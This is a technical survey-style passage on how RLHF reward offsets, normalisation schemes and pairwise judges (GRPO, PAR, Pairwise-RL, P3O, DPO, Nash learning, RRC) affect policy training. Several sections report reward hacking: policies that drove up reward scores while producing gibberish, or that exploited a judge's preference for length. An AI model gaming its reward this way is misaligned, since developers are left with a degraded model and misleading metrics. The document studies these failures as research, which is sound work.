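PPO removes the offset with its value model. The advantage of a whole answer is roughly r(x, y) + b(x) − V(x), so the offset disappears once V(x) includes b(x). Until then, the advantages of all answers to a prompt are too high or too low by the same amount. The value model has to predict the offset from the prompt, and a single pass through the data trains it on each prompt only once. Stiennon and colleagues started their value model from the reward model's parameters, so it did not have to learn the offset from scratch.

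With clipping, an offset that flips the sign of an advantage also changes which tokens drop out of the update, so its effects no longer cancel exactly, even on average. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) object to PPO in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* because two reward models that agree on every comparison can produce different updates.

GRPO has nothing to learn here. If every reward in a group rises by b(x), so does the group mean:

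$$(r_i + b) - \mathrm{mean}(r_1+b,\dots,r_G+b) = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

The standard deviation stays the same as well, so the offset cancels exactly in every update.

### Two prompts, four ways to normalise

Suppose a batch contains two prompts with two answers each. The answers to prompt 1 score 5.0 and 5.2, and the answers to prompt 2 score −3.0 and −2.0.

One option is to whiten the rewards over the batch, which means subtracting the mean of all four (1.3) and dividing by their standard deviation (3.82). The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes normalisation over the whole batch as part of the base version of the REINFORCE++ algorithm. With no other baseline, the update reinforces the worse answer to prompt 1, which has an advantage of 0.97, and suppresses the better answer to prompt 2, which has an advantage of −0.86.

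These mistakes cancel over many samples, as the derivation implies. In any one update, though, both answers to prompt 1 gain probability at the expense of answers the policy didn't sample. *REINFORCE++* (2025) defends whitening by arguing that the mean and standard deviation of a large batch are nearly constant, so estimating them causes almost no bias. This is correct, but a constant baseline can't adjust for differences between prompts, so the noise from the offsets remains. A second version of the algorithm subtracts the group mean before whitening.

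GRPO gives the worse answer −1 and the better answer +1 for both prompts. All four updates now go in the right direction, but a gap of 0.2 counts as much as a gap of 1.0. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per group, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.2 means 55% of people prefer the better answer, and a gap of 1.0 means 73% do. GRPO thus treats a nearly even split like a clear preference. The paper on Pref-GRPO, a method for training image generators, also reports this problem in practice.

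Larger groups preserve the relative spacing of their rewards, but the division still evens out differences between prompts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls the result a difficulty bias. It is easiest to calculate for rewards of 0 and 1, such as a verdict against a reference answer. If the policy earns 1 with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, GRPO weights a small improvement in p by

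$$w(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The weight is 2 when the policy succeeds half the time, and about 10 when it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time. Training therefore gives more weight to the prompts that are hardest and easiest for the policy.

A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, recommends it as a solution to the difficulty bias and warns that dividing by a very small standard deviation can also make gradients unstable. A compromise is to subtract the group mean and divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

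| Normalisation | Prompt 1: worse, better answer | Prompt 2: worse, better answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0, 5.2 | −3.0, −2.0 |
| Whitening over the batch | 0.97, 1.02 | −1.13, −0.86 |
| GRPO | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| Group mean only (Dr. GRPO) | −0.1, +0.1 | −0.5, +0.5 |
| Group mean, then batch standard deviation | −0.28, +0.28 | −1.39, +1.39 |

The best of the last three depends on whether a score gap means the same thing for every prompt. If it does, a larger gap should move the policy more, and dividing by the group's standard deviation loses useful information. If the scale of the scores varies from prompt to prompt, as Xu and colleagues argue, the division also removes spurious differences.

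Removing each prompt's offset from the scores doesn't harm policy training, because the policy doesn't choose its prompts. It can make the selection worse if developers also use the reward model to filter training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, kept the highest-scoring 30% of answers from a pool that covered many prompts. They then repeated the selection after subtracting the mean score of separate reference answers to each prompt. The subtraction preserved every ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected answers for all six reward models they tested, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The largest drop was for a model trained on comparisons. Its training loss did not constrain the offset, but its scores still carried some information about which prompts had good answers.

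### Centring on reference answers

Developers centred rewards long before GRPO. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the reference summaries in the dataset had a mean score of zero. This subtracts the same constant from every score, so the differences between prompts remain.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, subtract a separate baseline for each prompt. Before policy training begins, the starting model writes k answers to the prompt and the reward model scores them. PPO then uses the reward

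$$r_{\mathrm{RL}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r\big(x, y_j^{\mathrm{base}}\big)$$

The prompt offset is in both terms, so it cancels.

The team trained Llama 7B this way and compared it with ordinary PPO. GPT-4 judged the answers, and three people decided the cases where its verdicts were tied or inconsistent. With five baseline answers, the model trained with the new reward won 32% of comparisons on harmlessness prompts, lost 15% and tied the rest. On a separate safety dataset, it won 37% and lost 31%. The harmlessness test used only 100 prompts, and the paper gives two different margins for helpfulness, 23 and 18.5 points.

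With one baseline answer, the margin over PPO was about 3 points for both helpfulness and summarisation, and with three it was about 15. A small sample of answers can score well above or below the prompt's true average by chance, and this error acts as a new prompt offset.

Because the baseline is the same for every answer to a prompt, it cannot change the average policy-gradient update. Any benefit must come from less noise, an easier task for the value model, or the accompanying change in scale. Shen and colleagues first divided rewards by their running standard deviation. This kept growing during training, so the rewards shrank and learning slowed. They then used a different scaling factor, the ratio of the raw reward's running mean to the new reward's. But the raw reward's mean depends on the arbitrary level of the scores, so this factor does too.

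### Sigmoid shaping

Subtracting a baseline leaves very large gaps as they are. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, pass the difference through the logistic function, or sigmoid, and average over M reference answers from the starting model:

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_m^{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

They call this Preference As Reward (PAR) because each term is the probability that a response beats a reference answer. Xu and colleagues get that probability from a pairwise judge instead.

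The reward now lies between 0 and 1. It rises most steeply where the two scores are equal, which is roughly where the policy starts, and flattens as the policy's score rises above the references' scores. The flattening is useful because very high scores are less reliable. Fu and colleagues found that the predicted probability of beating the reference tracked the actual win rate up to about 0.8, but less closely above that.

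Shaping also solves the outlier problem in the egg example, where A's score of 10 made B's advantage negative. With a reference that scores 1, the shaped rewards for A, B and C are 1.00, 0.73 and 0.27, and B's advantage is +0.21.

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO, using several versions of the reward. They tested each policy on two sets of questions, AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

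| Reward used in PPO | AlpacaEval win rate against the starting model, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No policy training | 50% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
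| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

With the raw score, the measured reward kept rising while the answers got worse. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, one policy produced a meaningless string of technical and aerospace terms.

Standardising with a running mean and standard deviation is the most literal form of centring and rescaling, and it failed as badly as the raw score. It subtracts the same mean for all prompts, so the offsets remain. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum doesn't remove them either, but it worked, probably because it made the reward smaller relative to the KL penalty. In a separate test, raising that penalty tenfold also lowered the measured reward and improved the win rate.

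Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to the value model, because large and variable rewards are hard for it to predict. They prove that with bounded rewards the variance of the return, the total reward that the value model predicts, is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is a discount factor. In their experiments γ is 0.999, so the limit is one million, which is too high to explain much. A simpler and stronger argument is that a single reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. The value model's measured error was indeed smaller and steadier with PAR.

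Further tests on four language models support this explanation. Under PPO with raw rewards, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero and Llama 3.1-8B's also collapsed, while PAR kept both stable. Qwen3-4B improved steadily with either reward. Under GRPO, which has no value model, PAR made less difference. Llama 3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw rewards and ended near 0.62 with PAR, while Qwen3-4B finished at 0.84 with raw rewards and 0.81 with PAR. Even where PAR helped, it barely improved a run's best checkpoint. It mainly let developers train for longer before the policy got worse.

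GRPO's normalisation may be another reason for the smaller effect. If the reference answer to prompt 1 scores 2.0, the two answers, which score 5.0 and 5.2, get shaped rewards of 0.953 and 0.961. PAR has reduced the gap from 0.2 to 0.008 because both answers are already far better than the reference. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which turns the rewards back into −1 and +1.

PAR removes the reward model's arbitrary offset, but it too leaves average rewards higher on some prompts than on others. For example, the policy may beat the reference 95% of the time on one prompt and 40% on another. PPO's value model still has to learn these differences, although the rewards now all lie between 0 and 1.

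### What the corrections leave untouched

Centring, rescaling and sigmoid shaping all preserve the order of the answers to a prompt, so they cannot correct a wrong order. If a reward model gives a spoon behind the patient's head the higher score, it will still do so after any of these adjustments. They also leave the order unchanged when the Borda count reverses a majority's preference, or when the fit imposes an order on preferences that form a cycle.

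The corrections affect the spacing between scores differently. Sigmoid shaping caps the unbounded gaps that result from having one label per pair, and it undoes the stretching of near-certain preferences. Subtracting a baseline does neither. Dividing by the group's standard deviation limits the size of the advantages, but one extreme score can still determine whether the answers in the middle of the group gain or lose probability.

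A bounded reward can also slow the damage from ranking responses in the wrong order without stopping it. For example, Llama 3.1-8B's win rate fell under GRPO with PAR.

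## Second view: keep the comparison through policy training

Centring and shaping adjust a score after the reward model has produced it. Xu and colleagues at ByteDance think the model shouldn't be asked for an absolute score at all. A model that grades one answer at a time needs a scale that holds across all prompts, and comparisons within prompts don't supply one. Their method, Pairwise-RL, uses a judge that compares two answers, both when the judge is trained and when it is used to train the policy.

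### How Pairwise-RL works

The judge is a language model that answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether one answer is better than another. It learned to predict the right word from 261,760 human comparisons, so unlike a scalar reward model, it needs no extra output layer.

To make the verdict depend less on which answer comes first, the team put both orders of every pair into the same training batch and added this penalty:

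$$\big(p(\text{yes}\mid \text{is } y \text{ better than } y^*?) - p(\text{no}\mid \text{is } y^* \text{ better than } y?)\big)^2$$

Both terms express the same preference for y, so a consistent judge gives them the same probability. If the judge gives 0.8 for one order and 0.6 for the other, the penalty is 0.04. The team multiplies this by only 0.1, so it has little effect on a single pair. During policy training, the reward is the average of the two probabilities, here 0.7, which cancels much of the remaining position bias.

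This probability p is a logistic function of the gap z between the judge's internal scores for "yes" and "no", so its slope is

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

If the policy improves an answer enough to raise z by 0.1, the reward rises by 0.025 when the answer and the reference are evenly matched, by 0.005 when the answer already wins 95% of the time, and by 0.001 at 99%. Prompts on which the policy already wins therefore have little influence on the update, if the value model has learned to expect a high reward there. Xu and colleagues see this as protection against reward hacking, because the policy gains little by raising scores that are already high. The reward changes just as little when the policy nearly always loses to the reference, so the policy also learns slowly in that case.

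They support the argument with a bound on how far one gradient step of size α can move the policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \lesssim \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[A^2]\,\big(\mathrm{tr}\,F\big)^2$$

Here A is the advantage, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Halving every advantage cuts the bound to a quarter.

The reference also complicates the value model, because the reward depends on a text that the policy isn't given. Xu and colleagues include the reference in the value model's input, although they worry that this biases training. It shouldn't, because the reference is fixed in advance, and a baseline causes no bias as long as it doesn't depend on the token the policy is about to sample. The alternative, a value model trained on a scalar copy of the judge without the reference, did worse.

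### What the method gained

The team first compared the pairwise judge with a scalar reward model, using a small language model for both.

| Test set | Scalar model | Pairwise judge, first order | Pairwise judge, reversed order | Pairwise judge, average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain (Chinese) | 65.8% | 68.3% | 68.4% | 69.5% |
| Out-of-domain | 70.9% | 74.4% | 70.5% | 74.4% |

The pairwise judge and the scalar model were about equally accurate on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. On out-of-domain data, the pairwise judge was slightly less accurate than the scalar model when the responses were in reversed order, which shows that some position bias remained after training.

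The team then used PPO to train a 70-billion-parameter policy twice, once with each kind of reward. The pairwise version scored 52.3 overall on internal tests, compared with 50.9 for ordinary PPO. On public benchmarks, it gained most on KOR-Bench, which contains reasoning puzzles (54.2 against 50.2), GPQA, which contains hard science questions (55.1 against 52.1), and IFEval, which tests instruction following (86.7 against 84.3). It scored slightly lower on BBH, which tests reasoning (90.0 against 90.5), and LiveCodeBench, which tests programming (45.9 against 47.4).

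The paper gives one figure per model, without repeated runs or margins of error. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a report on another ByteDance model, mentions that two reinforcement learning runs of a reasoning model can differ by up to 10 points. The 70B policy may vary less, but an overall gain of 1.4 points could still be due to chance.

Even if the gain is real, its cause is unclear, because the pairwise version combines a more accurate judge, a bounded reward, a reference answer and a value model with extra input. Passing a scalar model's scores through the sigmoid against the same references, as Fu and colleagues do in PAR, would have separated the effect of the judge from the effect of bounding the reward. Xu and colleagues give a formula for this variant but report no run with it. They also chose a very weak KL penalty, 0.001, because they considered the pairwise judge robust. If ordinary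 PPO had the same penalty, its unbounded scores left it more exposed to reward hacking.

### What the reference answer does

Pairwise-RL also converts preferences into scalar rewards, because the probability of beating a reference is one number per answer, and PPO uses it just as it would use a fitted score. But this reward has a defined baseline, since 0.5 means that the answer is as good as the reference. How much that tells us about the answer depends on the reference.

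In the egg example, answers A, B and C scored 3, 2 and 0, and the reference scored 1. A better or worse reference would change the rewards considerably.

| Reference | Reward for A, B, C | Gap between A and C | GRPO advantage for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (scores −3) | 0.998, 0.993, 0.953 | 0.04 | 0.81, 0.60, −1.41 |
| Middling (scores 1) | 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97, 0.40, −1.37 |
| Strong (scores 5) | 0.119, 0.047, 0.007 | 0.11 | 1.32, −0.22, −1.10 |

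Under GRPO, the strong reference makes the correct but bare answer B less likely, while the weak one reinforces B almost as much as A. Under PPO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, a reference much better or worse than the policy's answers mainly weakens the training signal.

Developers can avoid this by updating the reference from the current policy during training. The comparisons then stay close, but the average reward stays near 0.5 however much the policy improves, so it no longer measures progress. The same answer might score 0.8 early in training and 0.4 later.

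If preferences form a cycle, even the order depends on the reference. Suppose again that people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 80 to 20. With A as the reference, C scores 0.8 and B scores 0.2, although 80% of people prefer B to C. The same contradiction arises with B or C as the reference.

Xu and colleagues tested how much the reference matters, again with a smaller model. Their references are answers from the policy's own starting model, although they call them "ground truth". For each prompt, they sampled n answers and kept the one that a scalar reward model scored highest.

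| Reference | Overall score of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| Single sample | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Better references helped, up to the best of 30 samples. The team suspects that beyond that point the scalar model's top scores are no longer reliable. The method therefore still relies on a scalar reward model, whose errors limit how good the references can get.

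Single samples did only 0.9 points worse than the worst of five, a difference that may also be due to chance. The team attributes it to uneven quality. A single sample may be excellent for one prompt and poor for the next, so a reward of 0.7 can mean different things for different prompts. This is the calibration problem that Pairwise-RL was meant to solve.

### References in developers' reports

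Two 2025 reports from developers describe rewards of this kind. *Seed1.5-Thinking* uses the judge from Pairwise-RL for tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing and translation. The judge compares two responses, and the reward is its probability of "yes" or "no". The report doesn't specify whether the second response is a fixed reference. It credits this reward with more stable training when such tasks run alongside checkable ones, but gives no figures.

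*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the company MiniMax, describes how the developers choose a reference answer for each open-ended prompt. Several models write candidate answers, and the developers select one through a Swiss-style tournament, which usually pairs candidates with similar records. The judge then scores each of the policy's answers −1 if it is worse than the reference, 0 if it is similar and 1 if it is better.

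Comparing answers did not prevent reward hacking in this case. The judge preferred longer answers regardless of reasoning quality, and corrections made before policy training often failed to stop the policy from exploiting this bias. The developers therefore monitor answer length during training and recalibrate the judge when answers grow longer without getting better. After recalibration, the same answer may earn a different reward, even against the same reference.

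### Updating on reward differences

Wu and colleagues keep the scalar reward model but let the policy see only the difference between two rewards. Their algorithm, Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), samples two answers to each prompt and uses each one's reward as the baseline for the other. Before clipping, the average update is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}\right]$$

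This makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, in proportion to the gap between their rewards. Any offset that the prompt adds to both rewards cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

The team calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an offset that depends on the prompt. They call an algorithm invariant if equivalent rewards lead to identical updates on the same data. They prove that P3O is invariant and that PPO is not, because PPO's value model has to learn the offset.

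GRPO, which came out the following year, is invariant too. Its unclipped update is the same as P3O's up to a constant factor when each group has two answers and there is no division by the standard deviation. The invariance argument therefore counts against PPO's learned baseline, but not against scalar rewards in general. P3O also inherits any ranking errors in the reward model's scores.

In tests on summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, P3O achieved higher reward than PPO for the same drift from the starting model. GPT-4 preferred its dialogue answers to PPO's 57% of the time. Xu and colleagues object that P3O treats a whole answer as one action, which makes it hard to tell which tokens contributed to the reward. They therefore kept PPO's token-level updates in Pairwise-RL.

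### Training without a reward model

DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, starts from the formula for the policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty of strength τ. Solving that formula for the reward gap and inserting the result into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

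where π_ref is the starting model. The policy has taken over the job of the scalar reward model, and each answer's score is τ log(π_θ/π_ref). Since an answer still has just one score, DPO can't represent a cycle either.

Wu and colleagues show that DPO's update points in the same direction as P3O's but has a different weight. P3O weights each pair by its reward gap. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly, and at the start of training it weights all pairs equally, whether the preference is narrow or clear. The team also ran DPO on fresh answers that the reward model had labelled. The resulting policy won 49.5% of comparisons with P3O when the reward model judged them but only 45.4% when GPT-4 did, and it had drifted further from the starting model.

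Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a related method for control tasks. They set the odds that one action beats another in the same state to the ratio of the policy's probabilities for them, raised to a power α. This is the Bradley–Terry model with α log π_θ as the score, so it also rules out cyclic preferences, although they say it doesn't assume a Bradley–Terry reward model.

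The method can also convert numerical rewards into preferences. It estimates the long-term values of two actions and records only which is higher. On six simulated control tasks, this matched or beat Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that learns directly from numerical rewards, so discarding the size of the differences did no visible harm there.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced identity preference optimisation (IPO), which drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes IPO as maximising the preference for the policy's answers over those of a fixed opponent. Since win probabilities differ by at most 1, training can raise the odds of one answer against another by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), or about 2.7 for τ = 1. IPO has no reward network, but it still gives each answer a single number, the probability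 that it beats the fixed opponent.

### Preferences as a game

A policy can learn to beat a fixed opponent and still lose to others. In the 80-to-20 cycle, a policy trained against A learns to produce C, which loses to B 80% of the time.

Munos and colleagues therefore look for a policy that does as well as possible against its most dangerous opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

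This is a game between two policies, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the cycle, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time, whereas training on the Bradley–Terry fit leaves the starting policy unchanged.

The game also favors the majority's first choice in the earlier example, where 60% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The Bradley–Terry fit puts B first, but the equilibrium policy always gives A, even if more paraphrases of B are added to the data. The game still doesn't measure how much people care, so the college-admissions chatbot would leave out the Pell Grant here too.

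Munos and colleagues add that the equilibrium is less sensitive to who the annotators are. In their example, three groups are indifferent between most answers, but the first prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B. If the first group makes up 31.3% of annotators and the others 34.3% each, a policy that maximises the fitted score always answers A. If the first group grows to 35.3% and the others shrink equally, the policy always answers B. The equilibrium moves only from 34.3% A, 34.3% B and 31.3% C to 32.3%, 32.3% and 35.3%. A KL penalty would make the policy's switch less abrupt, because the fitted scores are nearly equal in both cases.

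To find the equilibrium, the team samples an answer y from the policy and y′ from an opponent, and updates the policy with

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\left(P(y\succ y'\mid x) - \tfrac12 - \tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

Even here, the comparison enters the update as one number for y. Unlike in Pairwise-RL, the opponent changes along with the policy. In the version called Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model. Nash-MD provably converges to the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty, at least when the policy is a simple table of probabilities.

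Munos and colleagues tested several training opponents on Reddit summaries, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. A policy trained only against the starting model beat that model 94% of the time but lost 79% of its comparisons with a policy trained by self-play. This suggests that a fixed opponent stops being informative once the policy beats it easily. The best policy, trained against a blend close to its current self, won 59% of comparisons with the self-play policy and 60% with a policy trained by standard RLHF with a scalar reward. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison with RLHF isn't fair, because the two methods used different judges and the settings were not carefully tuned.

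A moving opponent can also keep the policy from settling. When preferences form a cycle, C is the best reply to a policy that mostly answers A, B is the best reply to C, and A is the best reply to B, so the policy may circle the equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple self-play method, equivalent to running IPO on fresh samples, converges with high probability, but it also identifies a possible stability limitation and proposes a stabilised version called Nash Prox.

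### Games with many steps

*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) extends the game to tasks with many steps, called Markov decision contests. A preference margin M measures how strongly a user prefers taking action a in state s to taking action a′ in state s′. A policy is optimal if its margin against every other policy, averaged over the states and actions that each policy visits in the long run, is at least zero.

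Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which M is the difference between two rewards. This requires the margin of A over C to equal the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C, which often isn't true. Suppose a user judges a robot by position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever option is better on two of the three. If A ranks first, second and third on these qualities, B ranks second, third and first, and C ranks third, first and second, the user prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

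The team proves that an optimal policy needs only the current state, not the past, and that an exact solution can be found in polynomial time, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. A task with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies that always take the same action in a given state, but the team's linear program solves the contest with 51 variables and 91 constraints. Both results assume a finite number of states and that no fixed policy can get stuck in separate parts of the task. For larger problems, the team offers an iterative algorithm, tested with neural networks on 13 contests.

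Colaço Carr and colleagues also write that pairwise methods consistently outperform scalar rewards on short tasks. One of the papers they cite for this is by Munos and colleagues, who say they did not set out to show that their method was better. The theory is better supported, but it covers preferences between individual steps of behaviour. To apply it to a judge who compares whole conversations, developers would first have to turn each verdict into preferences between steps.

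## Third view: compare the sampled answers with each other and reward wins

GRPO samples a group of answers to every prompt, so a pairwise judge can compare them with each other. Wang and colleagues use the judge only to rank the group, then reward each answer by its rank, so developers don't need to choose a reference answer.

This reward is closely related to self-play. An answer's win rate within its group estimates its chance of beating another answer sampled from the current policy, and self-play tries to raise that same chance. As with a reference answer that is updated along with the policy, we cannot use the average reward to tell whether training is working.

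If the judge always picks the answer that most people prefer, counting wins amounts to the Copeland rule, which follows the majority on each pair but ignores how large that majority is.

### From verdicts to rewards

Wang and colleagues developed Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC) after finding that pairwise judges rank answers much better than scalar models do, but train only slightly better policies when their probabilities are used as rewards. They think the probabilities limit the gain because they are too extreme. When a judge writes out its reasoning, that reasoning usually determines the verdict before the judge outputs it, so the probability of either verdict is close to 0 or 1. Such rewards barely distinguish a good answer from an excellent one. In a related test, with a judge that read one answer at a time, 88% of the label probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

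The team requires a reward to rank the answers correctly (order preservation) and to keep the gaps between rewards proportional to the gaps in true quality (margin awareness). A reward that differs from the true quality only by an offset and a positive scale factor meets both requirements, and GRPO's normalisation removes those differences.

RRC's basic reward is the number of wins times a factor α, which is 0.1 in the main experiments. The judge may give different verdicts on the same pair, so RRC can query it eight times and take the majority. The majority verdicts may still form a cycle. Suppose A beats B by 8 votes to 0, B beats C by 7 to 1, and C beats A by 5 to 3. Each answer has one win, so all three get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them.

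To break the cycle, RRC looks for the ranking that agrees with the most votes, a criterion known as the Kemeny rule. The order A, B, C agrees with 8 + 7 + 3 = 18 of the 24 votes, more than any other order. Checking every order takes too long for large groups, so as a shortcut RRC accepts the most lopsided verdicts first and discards any later verdict that would complete a cycle. Here, it accepts A over B, then B over C, and discards C over A.

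Leaving this step out lowered the trained policy's AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 0.6 points with a small judge and 1.9 points with a larger one. The step makes sense if cycles come from random errors by the judge. If people's preferences do form a cycle, the step imposes an order that those preferences don't have.

### Do win counts carry margins?

Wang and colleagues argue that win counts satisfy margin awareness because a much better answer beats more rivals. With four answers and a judge that always picks the better one, the answers win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.12, so the GRPO advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 however good the answers are.

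| True scores | Advantages from the true scores | Advantages from win counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 3, 2.9, 2.8, 0 | 0.66, 0.58, 0.50, −1.73 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

The answers in the second row are nearly equal, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation would hide this even if it had the true scores. Win counts do lose information in the third row, where three answers are almost equally good and one is bad. Training on the true scores makes all three good answers more likely, while training on win counts makes one of them less likely.

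The difference between two answers' win counts shows how many places apart they are in the ranking. In a group of four, this is a poor measure of how much they differ in quality. It is a better measure in a large group whose answers are spread evenly over the quality range, because two similar answers then have few others between them.

A judge's uncertainty can also carry some information about margins. If the judge picks the better answer 55% of the time when two answers are close and 95% of the time when they are far apart, the average number of wins over many updates reflects the difference. Majority voting makes the order more reliable but reduces this information about margins. A judge that picks the better answer 60% of the time on one query will pick it 71% of the time by a majority of eight, if ties are split evenly, and nearly always with enough votes.

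RRC's published algorithm also discards the sizes of the majorities after ranking the answers. Each answer's reward is α times the number of answers ranked below it, so the rewards of neighbouring answers always differ by α, whether the vote between them was 8 to 0 or 5 to 3. Rewarding each answer with its share of all votes would keep this information.

### Ties become full-sized updates

Now suppose the four answers are equally good and the judge picks a winner at random in each of the six comparisons. There are 64 possible sets of verdicts. In 24 of them the win counts are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and in another 24 they are 2, 2, 1 and 1, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. In the other 16, one answer wins or loses all its comparisons while the other three tie, and that answer gets an advantage of +1.73 or −1.73. The advantages are never all zero, because six wins can't be shared equally among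 four answers. GRPO rescales them to a standard deviation of 1, so the update is as large as it would be for answers of very different quality.

A consistent bias in the judge doesn't cancel out over many updates the way random verdicts do. If the judge favours the longest of several equally good answers, that answer gets the highest advantage every time, and the policy learns to write longer answers.

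Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, make a similar complaint about pointwise judges. As the policy improves, its answers become more alike, and a judge that scores them one at a time may score them all between 0.8 and 0.9. When they had a judge score the same answers repeatedly, the scores for a single answer varied about as much as the scores for different answers. GRPO magnifies this noise when it divides by the scores' small standard deviation.

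So both kinds of judge can produce large updates from small differences. A pointwise judge can avoid this by giving equal scores, which leave the policy unchanged. A pairwise judge could do the same if developers allowed ties, but RRC always requires a winner. Pairwise comparison is still worthwhile if the judge can distinguish similar answers better when given them together.

### What RRC gained

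Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 7,500 prompts, sampling eight answers to each. They trained judges with 3 or 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 human comparisons with written explanations. The main baseline rewards each answer with the judge's probability that it beats the policy's most probable answer. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter judge and a policy that reasons before it answers.

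| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy training | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Judge's probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Judge's probability, without written reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 | 43.6 |
| Ranking within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Ranking within the group, 8 votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
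| Wins against 8 anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Wins against 8 anchors, 8 votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

The paper's headline gains are from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard v2. Both higher scores come from the version with anchors and eight votes, and the two baseline scores come from different versions of the probability reward. Ranking the sampled answers against each other, with one vote per pair, gained 2.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.0 on Arena-Hard v2. Arena-Hard v2 has 500 prompts, so even the 3.2-point gain is only about 16 more wins.

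The anchors are answers that a fixed reference model generated before training, so the most successful version of RRC is closer to the second view than to the third. Wang and colleagues argue that anchors from the current policy would make training less stable, because the anchors would get better as the policy improves and the same answer would earn less. This objection also applies to ranking within the group, where all the rivals come from the current policy.

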